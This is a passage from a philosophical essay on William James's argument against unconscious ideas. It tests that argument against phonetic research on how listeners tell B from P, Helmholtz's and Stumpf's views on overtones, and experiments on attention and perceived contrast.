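Different things can have parts in common, as the chords C–E–G and C–E–A both contain C and E. So an opponent can agree with James that the two hearings of B are distinct, that they feel different and that attention made the difference, and still hold that a buzz was part of both. On this view, attention made the buzz more prominent, much as a pianist can bring out the middle note of a chord by playing it louder. James's charge does not apply to this opponent, because he is not treating two states as two editions of one idea.

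James can answer him only by denying that sensations have parts, which he did. James points out that when red and green light fall on the retina together, we see yellow. If feelings could mix, a person should be able to combine feelings of red and green into a feeling of yellow, which nobody can do. In his view, the two lights set up a third kind of process in the nerves, and the feeling of yellow goes directly with that process, without any feeling of red or green. He could likewise say of B that the sounds from the lips and the larynx act together on the ear and give the hearer one feeling.

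The sensation of yellow does seem to lack the parts that its cause has, but a single example can't show that every sensation is like that. When a trained musician picks out the middle note of a chord, it doesn't seem to her that something else has replaced the chord. James would reply that something else has replaced it, and that she is thinking of the strings or the keys. But without his general argument that feelings don't combine, we have no reason to prefer his description to hers. We would have to ask about each sensation whether it is more like yellow or more like the chord.

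Even so, a shared part would not give the opponents an example of an unconscious idea. If the woman felt the buzz yesterday without picking it out, it was conscious on both days. The opponents need a part that she did not feel at all yesterday but does feel today. A buzz she doesn't feel has no particular sound for her, so it is hard to see what it could have in common with the one she feels, except that both stand for the same thing in the world and play the same role in her thinking.

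James grants this. He admits that successive ideas may have a "similarity of cognitive or representative function", but denies that they have any other identity, and by his standards this similarity falls well short of making them one idea. Some philosophers, however, think that to be a certain idea is to represent a certain thing and play a certain role in thought. They could reply that James has conceded everything that matters to them. The two sides disagree about what an idea is, so learning more about consonants won't settle the dispute.

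### What the objection leaves open

Even if James is right about the buzz, some other unconscious state may have helped the woman tell B from P before her lesson, since neither of his two distinctions counts against that. James writes that when an idea is not conscious, "something else is, in its place", and he gives two candidates, a brain process and another conscious idea. He doesn't consider a different, unconscious idea, because he has already ruled out all unconscious ideas.

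Some of the evidence James reports makes unconscious mental states harder to rule out. A hypnotist draws a stroke on a board and tells his subject that it is not there, and the subject reports a clean board. While the subject looks away, the hypnotist surrounds the stroke with others exactly like it. The subject then points out each new stroke but always misses the original, regardless of the number or order of the strokes. James concludes that the man must distinguish the stroke "with great accuracy" in order to remain blind to it. This is very close to the premise of discrimination, and James accepts it here, although he thought a brain process was enough for the overtone in a friend's voice.

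James avoids unconscious perception by attributing the perception of the stroke to a second consciousness, cut off from the one that speaks. He thinks a hypnotised person who later carries out an order without knowing why has "a split-off, limited and buried, but yet a fully conscious, self" that attends to it. He presumably treats such people differently from the listener with the overtone because they gave other signs of a second consciousness, such as a hand that wrote answers to questions. Freud later objected that a consciousness whose owner knows nothing about it is harder to make sense of than an unconscious mental state. A subject in the experiment with the strokes could also have seen the original stroke perfectly well and given the same answers to oblige the hypnotist.

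James concluded from these cases that a person's testimony that he has felt nothing, "however sincere", never proves that no feeling was there. He did not apply this conclusion to the tenth proof, but it is relevant. If the woman swears that she never felt the buzz before her lesson, James can't treat her testimony as proof that he is right.

### Brentano and Husserl

Brentano had already rejected unconscious mental acts in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), without using James's two distinctions. He was partly answering an argument from infinite regress. If all mental acts are conscious, then a woman who hears a tone must be aware of her hearing, aware of that awareness, and so on forever. It seems the series can stop only if there is some act she is not aware of. Brentano replied that the series never starts, because a single act makes her aware of both the tone and her hearing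 of it. The tone is the act's primary object, and the hearing itself is its secondary object. He accepted that the idea of an unconscious mental act is not a contradiction in terms, but he examined the arguments for such acts and thought they all failed.

One can accept this and still disagree with James about the buzz. In lectures from around 1890, Brentano distinguished perceiving a part of one's experience from noticing it. On his view, the woman may have perceived the buzz for years as part of a conscious whole and noticed it only when her teacher mentioned it. One can then reject the premise of unconsciousness but keep much of the premise of identity, whereas James rejects both.

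Edmund Husserl, who had studied with Brentano, took up a related question in his lectures on the consciousness of time, begun in 1905 and published in 1928. He argued that a listener is conscious of the first moment of a note as it sounds, before she makes it an object of thought. She can reflect on that moment only when it is over, but he thought it absurd to say that it became conscious only then. To look back on it, she must have retained it, and she can retain only what she was conscious of. If she had not been conscious of it at the time, she also could not be aware of it as something that had once been "now".

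James would have agreed that reflection is a further act, directed at an experience that was already conscious. Husserl's argument works well for Leibniz's example of the noise that someone notices just after it stops, because the listener still has the noise in mind. It works much less well for the consonants, because when the woman hears the buzz, she is listening to a new B and no longer has in mind the ones she heard last year. Husserl gives us grounds for thinking that she heard those consciously too, but not for deciding whether she felt a buzz in them.

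### What James meant to deny

Readers of James still disagree about the scope of his objection. Weinberger (2000), in *William James and the Unconscious*, argued that psychologists had misunderstood James for a century. According to Weinberger, James was attacking the metaphysical doctrine that mental states consist of elementary mental units. Supporters of the doctrine had taken over the word "unconscious", which did not then mean what it means now. James accepted what psychologists today would call unconscious processes, and he contributed to their study with his ideas about habit, "subconscious incubation" and the "fringe", the dim awareness that surrounds whatever a person is thinking of.

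Weber (2012), in *James's Critiques of the Freudian Unconscious*, reads the same pages as a refutation of ten arguments for the unconscious mind. Freud repeated many of these arguments in his essay *The Unconscious* (1915) without mentioning that James had answered them. Weber therefore disagrees with some recent scholars who claim that James supported a Freudian unconscious, although he admits that James sometimes spoke generously of others' work.

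The context of the passage supports Weinberger, since James was defending his attack on the mind-stuff theory. But James's reply applies to more than mental atoms. He denies that a man's feeling for someone over several weeks was ever unconscious, and such a feeling is not a mental atom. He also says, without exception, that ideas exist only in a conscious condition. The fringe is a doubtful example for Weinberger too, because on James's account people feel it, however faintly.

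Much of the disagreement comes from writers using "unconscious" in different senses. A psychologist today who says that a listener processes an overtone unconsciously may mean only the kind of brain process that James accepted in the case of the friend's voice. Freud meant something stronger, a wish or thought that is unconscious in the strict sense. James could accept such brain processes while rejecting unconscious wishes and thoughts, as he did in the *Principles*.

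His later work does not clearly change this. *William James and Depth Psychology* dates his theories of the subconscious to the 1890s and finds their settled form in the unpublished lectures on exceptional mental states he gave in 1896. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), he made the subconscious the main route by which mystical experiences transform people. He could say all this without taking back his objection to the tenth proof if he still pictured the subconscious as a buried consciousness, like the one he attributed to hypnotised subjects. In *Toward a Pragmatist Acknowledgment of the Freudian Unconscious*, Colapietro finds a closer American forerunner of Freud in James's friend Charles Peirce, who had criticised the *Principles* in a review.

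## The consonant example tested against what is known about speech

The tenth proof assumes that English speakers tell B from P by the buzz. James did not dispute this, and in his reply he wrote of a "laryngeal contribution" that makes B and V differ from P and F. But phoneticians have since found that people often don't rely on a buzz to tell "bat" from "pat".

### How the larynx makes a buzz

If you put a hand on your throat and say a long "zzz", then a long "sss", you can feel the throat vibrate during the first and go still during the second, although the tongue hardly moves. The vibration, which phoneticians call voicing, comes from the vocal folds, two flaps of tissue in the larynx. To say Z, a speaker brings the folds close together. Air from the lungs pushes them apart, they spring back, and the cycle repeats, often more than a hundred times a second. To say S, the speaker holds them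 apart, so the air passes through freely and only the hiss at the tongue remains.

B and P are harder to test in this way because nobody can hold them for long. To make either sound, the speaker shuts her lips, lets air build up behind them and then releases it into the vowel. The vowel in "bat" and "pat" is voiced, so the throat buzzes at some point in both words. If B is simply P with a buzz added, the buzz would most naturally come during the short closure before the lips open.

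### When the voice starts

The linguists Lisker and Abramson (1964), in *A Cross-Language Study of Voicing in Initial Stops*, looked for the buzz there. They recorded seventeen speakers of eleven languages and measured the time from the release of each consonant to the start of voicing, which they called voice onset time. The number is negative if voicing starts before the release. These are some of their results for words spoken in isolation, in thousandths of a second:

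| Consonant | Average voice onset time | Range | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English B, most speakers | +1 | 0 to 5 | 51 |
| English B, one speaker | −101 | −130 to −20 | 17 |
| English P | +58 | 20 to 120 | 102 |
| Puerto Rican Spanish B | −138 | −235 to −60 | 17 |
| Puerto Rican Spanish P | +4 | 0 to 15 | 20 |

Only one of the four English speakers regularly voiced B with closed lips. The other three were silent while their lips were closed, as they were for P, and began voicing almost exactly when their lips opened. The timing of their B was much like that of a Spanish speaker's P.

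For these three speakers, the opponents' description is nearly the wrong way round. In P, the voice starts about six hundredths of a second after the lips open, and breath noise fills the gap. Anyone can feel this breath by holding a palm in front of the mouth and saying "pat" and then "bat". If we had to describe one consonant as the other with something added, we could just as well describe P as B with added breath.

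The opponents could answer that the larynx still makes the difference, since the voice starts sooner in "bat" than in "pat". This answer has some support. Lisker and Abramson regarded the puff as an automatic result of starting the voice late, and Haskins Laboratories, the speech research centre where they worked, credits them with showing that many of the acoustic differences between such consonants arise from voice onset time. But the earlier start is a difference in the timing of two events that occur in both words, not an ingredient that B has and P lacks. A listener can hear how two events are related in time without hearing a third event, just as one can hear whether two people clapped together.

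If the woman says "bat" in her usual way when her teacher tells her to listen for the buzz, the vibration under her fingers may be just the start of the vowel. If she draws out the B to give herself more to listen to, she may well start her voice before she opens her lips, and then she hears a buzz that her ordinary B did not have. In either case she has discovered something real about her throat, but it may not be what she had been using to tell the words apart.

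### Rapid and rabid

The example fits actual speech better in the middle of a word, where English speakers usually do voice a B during the closure. But B and P also differ there in many other ways. Lisker (1986), in *"Voicing" in English*, listed the features that can signal B or P in words such as "rabid" and "rapid". Besides voicing, they include the length of the vowel before the consonant, the length of the closure, the loudness of the burst when the lips open, and the pitch of the voice on either side. *Voicing in English revisited* (2012), a later set of measurements, counts sixteen cues in his list.

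Lisker, in *Orchestrating Acoustic Cues to Linguistic Effect*, tested three of these on listeners. He took recordings of one American saying "I think it's rabid" and "I think it's rapid", and edited the buzz, the length of the closure and the length of the stretch before it. Twelve people with no training in phonetics heard each of the sixteen resulting versions five times. When he removed only the buzz from "rabid", they still heard "rabid" 95 per cent of the time. When he also lengthened the closure from 60 to 120 milliseconds, the figure fell to 15 per cent.

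Adding a buzz had a much larger effect than removing one. When Lisker put a buzz into the closure of "rapid", his listeners heard "rapid" only 12 per cent of the time. This result supports the opponents, because the two versions of "rapid" differed only in the buzz, so the listeners must have used it to tell them apart. But in ordinary speech the buzz comes with other cues, and someone who could recognise "rabid" without the buzz may not have relied on it when it was present. Lisker suspected that some cues may be decisive only in artificial combinations created by experimenters.

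The most useful cue to the consonant at the end of a word may be the vowel before it. People say the vowel of "cab" for longer than the vowel of "cap", and Luce and Charles-Luce (1985) concluded that in connected speech, vowel length is the most reliable sign of whether a final stop is voiced. A listener who relies on it tells the two words apart largely by how long the vowel lasts. But if someone asked her where the words differ, she would almost certainly point to the last letter.

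### Whispering

When people whisper, their vocal folds do not vibrate. If this vibration were the only difference between B and P, a whispered "bat" and a whispered "pat" would sound the same.

In *The Perception of 'Voicing' in Whispered Stop Consonants*, Baker and Whiteside recorded themselves whispering short English words and played the recordings to ten listeners. For each recording the listener chose between two words, such as "a pat" and "a bat", and could replay it as often as she liked. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. The listeners were right 77 per cent of the time when the consonant came at the start of the word and 96 per cent when it came at the end. Vowel length probably accounts for much of the 96 per cent, since the whispered vowels averaged 245 milliseconds before the "voiced" consonants and 173 before the others.

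Listeners did worse on B than the average for the start of the word suggests. They identified the male speaker's whispered initial B correctly only 41 per cent of the time, and more often took it for P. Baker and Whiteside also cite an experiment by Munro in which three listeners identified whispered B and P correctly 63 per cent of the time, only modestly above chance.

Whispering makes B and P harder to tell apart, but this may not support the opponents, because whispering removes more than the buzz. A whispered vowel is made of breath noise, so the listener also can't hear when the voice starts, which might be why a whispered B so often sounds like a P. The experiments show that listeners can tell B from P without the buzz, though with more mistakes. They don't show how much listeners use the buzz when people speak aloud.

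### Z and S, V and F

James's opponents also listed Z with S and V with F, and these pairs support their case better. A speaker can hold a Z for several seconds, and the vocal folds vibrate the whole time. Someone who hears a long "zzz" and an equally long "sss" almost has to rely on the buzz to tell them apart.

In words, even these pairs differ in other ways, including length. In *Duration as a Cue for Phonological Voicing Contrast in Whispered Czech*, Svatošová and Bořil asked ten people to read made-up words aloud and in a whisper. Czech suits this test because its speakers mark the contrast mainly by whether the vocal folds vibrate, whereas English speakers rely heavily on the puff of breath. Between vowels, S lasted about 1.6 times as long as Z in ordinary speech and 1.35 times as long in a whisper. For F and V, the ratios were about 1.7 and 1.5. When 29 listeners tried to identify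 the whispered consonants, which included stops as well as these pairs, they were right 78 per cent of the time.

F and V were among the pairs listeners recognised best, but this does not show that V is F with a buzz. Svatošová and Bořil point out that a Czech V often has little of F's friction, so the listeners could have used that difference as well as the length. We also cannot assume that English speakers would do equally well.

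The woman is most likely to have been using what she later notices when the sound is a long "zzz", but that is also when she is least likely to have missed it. Anyone who hears the sound hears that it buzzes. By putting a hand on her throat, she mainly learns where the buzz comes from, and James could call that new knowledge about a sensation she already had. The opponents need an element that people use but fail to notice. They can be fairly sure that people use the buzz in a long Z, and that people have not noticed a buzz in a B at the start of a word, but it is much harder to find one consonant for which they can be sure of both use and failure to notice.

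### Infants

The opponents were right that people can use a difference between sounds long before they can say what it is. Eimas, Siqueland and colleagues (1971), in *Speech Perception in Infants*, showed this with babies aged one and four months. Each baby sucked on a dummy connected to a pressure gauge, and the faster it sucked, the louder a synthetic syllable became. Babies will suck faster to hear a new sound, but they lose interest after some minutes. Once a baby's sucking rate had dropped by at least a fifth for two minutes running, the experimenters changed the syllable for some babies and kept it the same for others. A baby that sped up again after a change had presumably detected it.

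Adults hear "ba" when the voice starts less than about 25 milliseconds after the release, and "pa" when it starts later. For sixteen babies, the experimenters changed this voice onset time from 20 to 40 milliseconds, which takes an adult from "ba" to "pa". For another sixteen, they made an equally large change, from −20 to 0 or from 60 to 80, that an adult would not hear as a change of consonant. For twenty more, the sound stayed the same. Only the first group reliably sucked faster, and their recovery was significantly greater than either other group's.

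The first group's two syllables are awkward for the view that B has a buzz and P lacks one. The voice starts after the release in both, so neither has a buzz before the release. The babies detected that the voice started later in one than in the other.

Eimas and colleagues suggested that people are born with a way of perceiving speech as speech. Later work makes this less certain, because infants can also tell pairs of non-speech sounds apart by the time between the start of one sound and the start of the other. They seem to sort these pairs into categories too, although the boundaries are somewhat different from those for speech. The babies Eimas and colleagues studied may therefore have relied on a general feature of hearing. Either explanation allows a baby to use a contrast that it can't analyse, so the choice between them matters little to the tenth proof.

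More importantly, the experiment can't show what the babies experienced. *Speech Perception*, a review of research in the field, explains that babies give no visible sign that they are listening, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures such as sucking. A change in sucking is good evidence that the baby's hearing responded to the difference, but much weaker evidence that the difference was in the baby's mind, as the premise of discrimination claims.

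### Adults who never learned to read

In *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?*, Morais, Cary and colleagues (1979) tested sixty adults from a poor farming district of Portugal. Thirty could not read, and the other thirty came from the same background but had learned to read at age fifteen or later. Some had to remove the first sound of whatever the experimenter said, and some had to add a sound at the beginning, changing "osa" to "posa", for example. Everyone had fifteen practice trials in which the experimenter corrected mistakes.

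Morais and colleagues relied mainly on the trials with made-up words, because someone can get from one real word to another by thinking of words that sound similar. On these trials, the people who could not read were right 19 per cent of the time, and those who had learned to read late were right 72 per cent of the time. Half of the people who could not read got every trial wrong, while none of the late learners did. People who could not read could still sometimes rearrange syllables. When Cary and Morais tested twelve others, they correctly reversed the order of two syllables 48 per cent of the time, but reversed single sounds correctly only 9 per cent of the time.

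The woman can pick out the B in "bat" and has only failed to notice something in it, while many of these people could not even separate the first consonant from the rest of the word. But they had talked and listened all their lives, so they must have told many such words apart. Adrián, Alegria Iscoa and Morais (1995) tested this directly with Spanish speakers who could not read. The speakers were good at telling apart syllables that differed very slightly, but did very badly when they had to delete or reverse single sounds. Hardly any of them scored as well on those tasks as people who could read even a little.

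Morais, Bertelson and colleagues (1986) found the same difficulty with initial consonants in new groups of adults. The difficulty does not extend to every kind of analysis. Bertelson, De Gelder and colleagues (1989) found that Brazilian adults who could not read, when given continuous feedback on their answers, had some success at judging rhymes and at removing a vowel from the start of a word when the vowel was a syllable by itself. Such a vowel is easier to separate because people can say it alone, whereas nobody can say a B without adding at least a little of some vowel.

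Morais and colleagues cautioned that people who can't pick out single sounds may still divide speech into such sounds "at an unconscious level" when they listen. Equally, a reader's ability to pick them out doesn't show that she hears speech by first dividing it that way. In a later review, Morais rejected the assumption that people become conscious of the units of speech in the same order as they process them. The premise of discrimination involves a similar assumption, since the opponents take what the woman finds by attending as a guide to how she recognised the word before she attended.

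### What could have told the words apart

The opponents could use a better example than the buzz, the puff of breath in "pat". Most English speakers have never noticed it, but they can find it as soon as someone points it out. Unlike the buzz, the puff goes with a difference in timing that separates "pat" from "bat", and experiments with synthetic speech show that listeners respond to that timing. But the opponents need measurements and experiments to know that the puff is the better example, because the buzz seems just as convincing to anyone who listens for it. Finding an element by attention is therefore not enough to show that one had been using it.

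If the woman did use the puff, she may have had an unconscious sensation of it, as the opponents would say, or she may have heard "pat" and "bat" as two different wholes, as someone at dusk sees a black cushion and a grey one without seeing red or blue. The work on adults' hearing that Eimas and colleagues describe fits the second account well. Adults easily tell apart two syllables on opposite sides of the boundary between "ba" and "pa", but they do little better than chance with two on the same side, even when the difference in timing is just as large. So they hear a change of consonant where they do not seem to hear a delay. A believer in unconscious sensations can reply that the delay was sensed unconsciously in both cases, but the results don't require this.

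The believer would do better to consider how listeners use the cues together than to look for a sensation of each one. Listeners treat buzz, closure, vowel length and breath as signs of one consonant, though they are very different. *Voicing in English revisited* reports that many researchers found no single cue that is always present and concluded that listeners use specialised representations, for instance of the movements the speaker must have made. On that view, the woman's mind represented, without her knowing it, what the speaker's larynx was doing, which is close to what James's opponents believed. Alternatively, her auditory system may add up many unreliable cues and identify the consonant as B or P without representing a larynx. James could accept this as one of his brain processes.

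Both possibilities are compatible with the conscious difference that James would insist on, since the woman hears "bat" and "pat" as different words, whatever happens in her before she hears them. And even if she unconsciously represents the speaker's larynx, that representation need not resemble a buzz. She could form it from the length of a vowel, even when the speaker's closure was silent. To show that the very thing a listener later notices was already in her sensation, the opponents would need an example where that thing is certainly present in the sound every time and she can learn to hear it, such as an overtone in a musical note.

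## Does attention find parts of a sensation or produce them?

Unlike the buzz in an English B, an overtone is certainly present in the sound. A string vibrates as a whole, which produces its lowest tone, and also in halves, thirds, quarters and so on, which produce overtones at two, three, four or more times that frequency. Acousticians call all these tones the partials of the note. A microphone picks up all of them, but most people hear a single note until someone teaches them to listen for more. They then discover something in the sound, but the premise of discovery is the further claim that they discover it in their sensation.

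### How to hear an overtone

The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described an exercise that anyone with a piano can try. The listener softly plays the G above middle C, lets it die away, then strikes the C below middle C hard and keeps listening for the G. The G has three times the frequency of the low C, so it is one of that note's partials, and many people can hear it there. Helmholtz also used resonators, hollow vessels that strengthen one tone when held to the ear. As the listener slowly takes the resonator away, the tone gets fainter, but she can often still hear it unaided.

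He thought we need such help because we rarely hear a simple tone alone. Even a tuning fork gives weak overtones when struck hard. The notes of a chord are easier to pick out, since we have heard each of them alone many times. We also have no use for hearing the partials separately. We recognize a violin by their mixture, and someone who heard each partial as a separate tone might think there were more instruments than there are.

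In the passages that James quotes, Helmholtz distinguishes two ways of perceiving a sensation. A person perceives it "synthetically" if it affects what she thinks she is hearing but she can't tell which part of her sensation is responsible. She perceives it "analytically" if she picks it out as one part among others. On this account an overtone is a sensation in both cases, and attention only changes how she perceives it. His evidence is that her judgement of the whole changes when the cause of the sensation she can't pick out changes. For example, a violin without its overtones no longer sounds like a violin. This is the premise of discrimination again, and it has the same weakness, since a single sensation produced by the fundamental and overtones together would also change if some of the overtones were missing.

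Not all of Helmholtz's other examples support him. Small fibres and grains inside the eye cast shadows on the retina, and people often notice these "floaters" only when an illness makes them worry about their eyes. They then insist that the specks came with the illness. Perhaps they had sensations of the specks all along. But Helmholtz also knew an old gentleman who had to cover one eye and found that the other was blind, and must have been blind for years. He discovered that he lacked sensations he thought he had. Each eye also has a blind spot big enough to hide a man's face six or seven feet away. Finding it doesn't uncover an unnoticed sensation, because that part of the eye doesn't sense light.

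Helmholtz's remarks on the stereoscope come close to conceding that a perception need not contain the sensations that produce it. The stereoscope shows each eye a slightly different flat picture, and the viewer sees a single solid scene. Helmholtz says that the two sensations fuse into a third perception "entirely different from either". We can separate the two pictures by shutting one eye and then the other, but this changes what reaches the brain, so it doesn't show that the solid scene contained two flat ones.

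### Peppermint and lemonade

Carl Stumpf, a German philosopher and psychologist who had studied with Brentano, argued in his *Tonpsychologie* (1883) that we can have sensations without noticing them. When we walk into a warm room that smells of something, he said, we sense both the warmth and the smell even if we attend to neither. He thought it would be strange if we first sensed a single simple quality that turned into warmth and a smell as soon as we attended. He also argued that someone who has learned to find the coolness in peppermint oil can remember the earlier sensation and recognise that the coolness was part of it.

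Stumpf's teacher Hermann Lotze made a more cautious point, which James also quotes. A person who receives many impressions at once may have a confused general feeling and not distinguish them clearly, but it doesn't follow that she positively perceives them as one.

James disagreed with all three. He held that what Helmholtz called a fusion of many sensations was one sensation, produced by many bodily conditions acting together. In a later chapter he returned to the taste of lemonade, which he wrote is simple to a child. Later the child learns to perceive the sourness, sweetness, coolness and lemon aroma separately, and people infer that the taste was never as simple as it seemed. James thought they were again mistaking two states of mind, the early taste and the later perception, for a single state.

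Stumpf's appeal to memory is weak, since someone who now knows that peppermint is cool may read the coolness into her memory. The warm room is a better example, because it is hard to believe that warmth and a smell begin as one simple quality. But warmth and smell come through different senses, and an adult has met each without the other thousands of times, whereas the partials of a note come through one ear together and she has seldom met them apart. Stumpf could therefore be right that warmth and smell are distinct before we attend to them, but wrong that the partials are.

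When a listener comes to hear the G in a low C, it would be better to say that she now has a complex sensation that includes a G, though her earlier one may not have, than that she has only noticed a resemblance between the two notes. James might say the latter, since he holds that people who see blue and yellow "in" a green mean only that the green resembles those colors. But the listener can hum the G she hears and tell it from the A next to it, so the resemblance would have to be remarkably exact.

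### Köhler's complaint

Wolfgang Köhler, a student of Stumpf's who later helped found Gestalt psychology, criticized the appeal to unnoticed sensations in a 1913 article. Psychologists commonly assumed that a given stimulus to a sense organ always produces the same sensation. If people reported something different, a defender of the assumption could reply that they had the sensation but didn't notice it, or that they noticed it but misjudged it, so no report could count against the assumption. Köhler also thought these replies gave psychologists an excuse to explain away the experiences they should have been studying.

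He was right about the general assumption, but some particular claims of this kind can be tested. In his chapter on sensation, James includes a long account by his pupil E. B. Delabarre of one such claim. If you put a scrap of grey paper on a green background and cover both with thin white paper, the grey looks rose-red. Helmholtz thought the sensation of grey stayed the same and the viewer misjudged it. On his account, she takes the green to be a transparent covering over everything and decides that anything that looks grey through it must really be reddish.

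The physiologist Ewald Hering tested this by laying bars of grey paper, five millimetres wide and five millimetres apart, on green under the thin paper. There was as much grey as green, and viewers had no reason to take the green for a covering. The bars still looked strongly coloured. Hering concluded that light on one part of the retina changes how the neighbouring parts respond, which changes the sensation itself.

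Helmholtz's explanation could be proved wrong because he had said what mistake people would make and when. The claim that a listener had an unnoticed sensation of an overtone makes no such prediction until someone says what the sensation does that a process in her ear or brain would not. But Köhler's complaint also applies to anyone who is certain that there was no such sensation, because that claim makes no prediction either.

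### What must come first

Even so, the two sides could agree about when people can analyse a sensation. James held as a fundamental principle that nobody can analyse an impression whose elements they have never experienced separately. If all cold things were wet and all wet things were cold, we would probably never distinguish coldness from wetness. A person who has never tasted asafoetida, a strong-smelling resin, won't find it in Worcestershire sauce.

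We experience few elements entirely on their own, so he added a second way of learning to pick them out. If an element appears in different combinations, we gradually learn to notice it by itself. He borrowed an example from the philosopher James Martineau. Someone who sees a red ivory ball for the first time, and then a white one, notices the colour because it has changed. If an egg then replaces the white ball, they notice the shape too. Differences in strength also help. No one knows what the dryness of a dry wine tastes like by itself, but we can taste a series of wines that differ in dryness and imagine where the series would end.

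This explains why the glottis is so hard to feel and the sourness of lemonade so easy to find. It also fits an experiment on touch by A. W. Volkmann and Gustav Fechner, who pressed the two points of a compass on their own skin. Within a single sitting, practice more than halved the distance at which they could feel two points. On the tip of the little finger, they at first needed a gap of one Paris line, a little over two millimetres. After they had exercised only the other fingers, half a line was enough. Since the little finger had no practice, its nerves had probably responded differently to one point and to two points half a line apart from the start. James supposed that remembering a clear doubleness felt elsewhere helped them to find a faint one.

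James described the same process in hearing. The listener forms an image of the overtone, and the image "seems to welcome its own mate from out of the compound". It strengthens the feeling of that constituent and weakens the feeling of the others, until the compound breaks into parts. This is hard to reconcile with his attack on the mind-stuff theory, in which he denied that feelings are made of other feelings. An image can't match or strengthen a feeling that the compound doesn't contain. Only a few pages earlier, he says that when we notice new details, a new thought replaces the old one, which doesn't split up.

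On the most charitable reading, the compound is the sound, or the response of the nerves to it. The image of a G makes the brain readier to respond to the G in the note, and a new sensation results. He says as much in a footnote, where he claims that Helmholtz's conditions for analysis apply just as naturally if analysis works by producing new feelings. This removes the contradiction, but it treats his vivid description as a figure of speech. And if an image helps to produce the new sensation, perhaps it can produce it unaided. The listener would then hear a G whether or not there was one in the note, as someone waiting for a visitor hears footsteps in every noise.

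### Dennett's guitar string

In *Quining Qualia*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) uses an overtone to attack the idea of simple, indescribable sensations. He asks the reader to pluck the lowest string of a guitar and listen for parts in the sound. Many people would say it has none and is just "guitarish". The reader then plucks the string again with a finger resting lightly over the octave fret, halfway along the string, which gives a purer sound an octave higher. Some people call this a new sound, and others say that the bottom has dropped out of the old one. When the reader plucks the open string a third time, the higher sound is now surprisingly distinct within the note, like a note in a chord.

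Dennett concludes that the complexity was "there all along". The listener had relied on it from the start, because the pattern of overtones helped her recognize a guitar rather than a lute or a harpsichord. This is much like the tenth proof so far, but Dennett doesn't infer that she had a hidden sensation of the overtone. He says that her experience changed dramatically between the first plucking and the third, while the complex property of the sound she was responding to stayed the same. An opponent of unconscious sensations could agree with all of this.

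He is arguing against the belief in qualia, properties of experience that are supposed to be intrinsic, private, impossible to describe and directly known to the person who has them. The first sound seemed to have such a quality, but after ten seconds with a guitar she could describe part of it. It had seemed simple only because she could not yet distinguish its parts, an ability that improves with practice. Hers has improved only a little. Touching the string at its halfway point silences the lowest tone and every second partial above it but leaves the rest, so the sound she isolated is another compound, which she could also learn to analyse.

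Dennett argues that the listener can't tell whether the first plucking sounded different to her or sounded the same while she had less access to it. Suppose a woman wakes up and finds that grass looks red. A surgeon might have crossed the pathways from her eyes, or left them alone and altered the links through which she compares today's colours with those she remembers. She would be equally startled either way and couldn't tell from her experience which he had done. Similarly, the listener's impression that the note has changed fits either a new sensation or a new way of accessing an old one. Stumpf and his critics both thought that one of these must be true. Dennett rejects the idea of a quality that could stay the same or change independently of how the listener reacts to it, so for him there may be nothing left to find out.

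Others accept the part about information but keep the qualia. In *Rescuing Qualia*, Graham (2021) identifies qualia with information that passes through the nervous system and represents features of the environment. If the information from the string was the same at the first and third pluckings, this seems to imply that the quale was the same too, and that the listener had failed to notice most of it, which is close to Helmholtz's view. Avoiding that view would require counting as qualia only the information that she can use in some further way, such as describing it.

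### How many overtones people can pick out

The Dutch hearing researcher Reinier Plomp devised an experiment that answers the suspicion that listeners only imagine overtones. In *The Ear as a Frequency Analyzer* (1964), listeners could switch between a note with many partials and two simple tones, one matching a partial of the note and the other halfway between two partials. They had to say which simple tone was in the note. A listener who merely went on imagining whatever she had just heard would imagine both tones equally well and be right half the time. Plomp's listeners did much better than that for roughly the first five to eight partials, but little better than chance for higher ones.

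The limit comes mainly from the ear. Different places along a membrane in the inner ear respond best to different frequencies. Low partials affect separate places, but the ear separates high frequencies more coarsely, so the effects of high partials overlap. In *Pitch Discrimination of Diotic and Dichotic Tone Complexes*, Bernstein and Oxenham (2003) made the task easier by switching the partial on and off to draw attention to it. Listeners compared it with a simple tone and were right at least three-quarters of the time for about the first ten partials. When the odd-numbered partials went to one ear and the even-numbered ones to the other, so that neighbouring partials no longer interfered with each other, the number rose to about twenty.

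So attention doesn't produce the overtones. A listener can pick out only those that her ears have already separated, and her ears did this before her first lesson. This is good evidence for the premise of discovery if "in the sensation" means in what the ear sends to the brain. But Helmholtz meant more than that, and a separate response in the ear need not be a separate sensation.

Another result counts slightly against Helmholtz. In *Thresholds for Hearing Mistuned Partials as Separate Tones in Harmonic Complexes*, Moore, Glasberg and Peters (1986) shifted one partial of a note away from its proper frequency. A shift of about two per cent was usually enough for a low partial to stand out as a separate tone. The ear separates a low partial about equally well whether or not it is in tune, so whether a listener hears one sound or two depends on a later stage, at which the brain apparently groups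 partials that fit together as coming from one source. The simplest description is that the listener had one sensation before the shift and two after it. Helmholtz could still say that she had two all along and the grouping kept her from noticing, but he would need a reason other than the separation in the ear.

All these experimenters also gave their listeners something James thought they needed, either a tone to compare or a partial that changed while the others stayed the same. No listener had to find an overtone that had never varied and that she had never heard alone.

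### Attention and contrast

Experiments on vision bear more directly on whether attention alters what it is directed at. In *Attention Alters Appearance*, Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) had people look at a point in the middle of a screen. A dot flashed at the middle or to one side, and a moment later two patches of blurred stripes appeared briefly, one on each side. People reported the tilt of the stripes in whichever patch had the higher contrast. When the dot had flashed to one side, they tended to choose the patch on that side. A patch of 22 per cent contrast there appeared to have about the same contrast as a 28 per cent patch on the other side.

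The two patches might have looked alike, and people might simply have favoured the side with the dot. To test this, Carrasco and her colleagues asked people to report the patch with the lower contrast. People chose the patch near the dot less often, whereas a habit of favouring the dot's side would have made them choose it more often. The effect also disappeared when the patches came half a second after the dot, by which time a flash no longer holds attention in the same way.

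Schneider and Komlos disputed this in *Attention Biases Decisions but Does Not Alter Appearance* (2008). They asked people whether the two patches were equal. If the dot makes a patch look stronger, people should most often answer "equal" when the patch near the dot is really a little weaker. Schneider and Komlos found no such shift. Anton-Erxleben, Abrams and Carrasco (2010) replied that questions about equality are a less sensitive test, and reported a shift with both kinds of question. Beck and Schneider argued in 2017 that attention may make a patch more salient without making its contrast look higher, but Carrasco and Barbot concluded from a 2019 review that attention changes how contrast and other features look.

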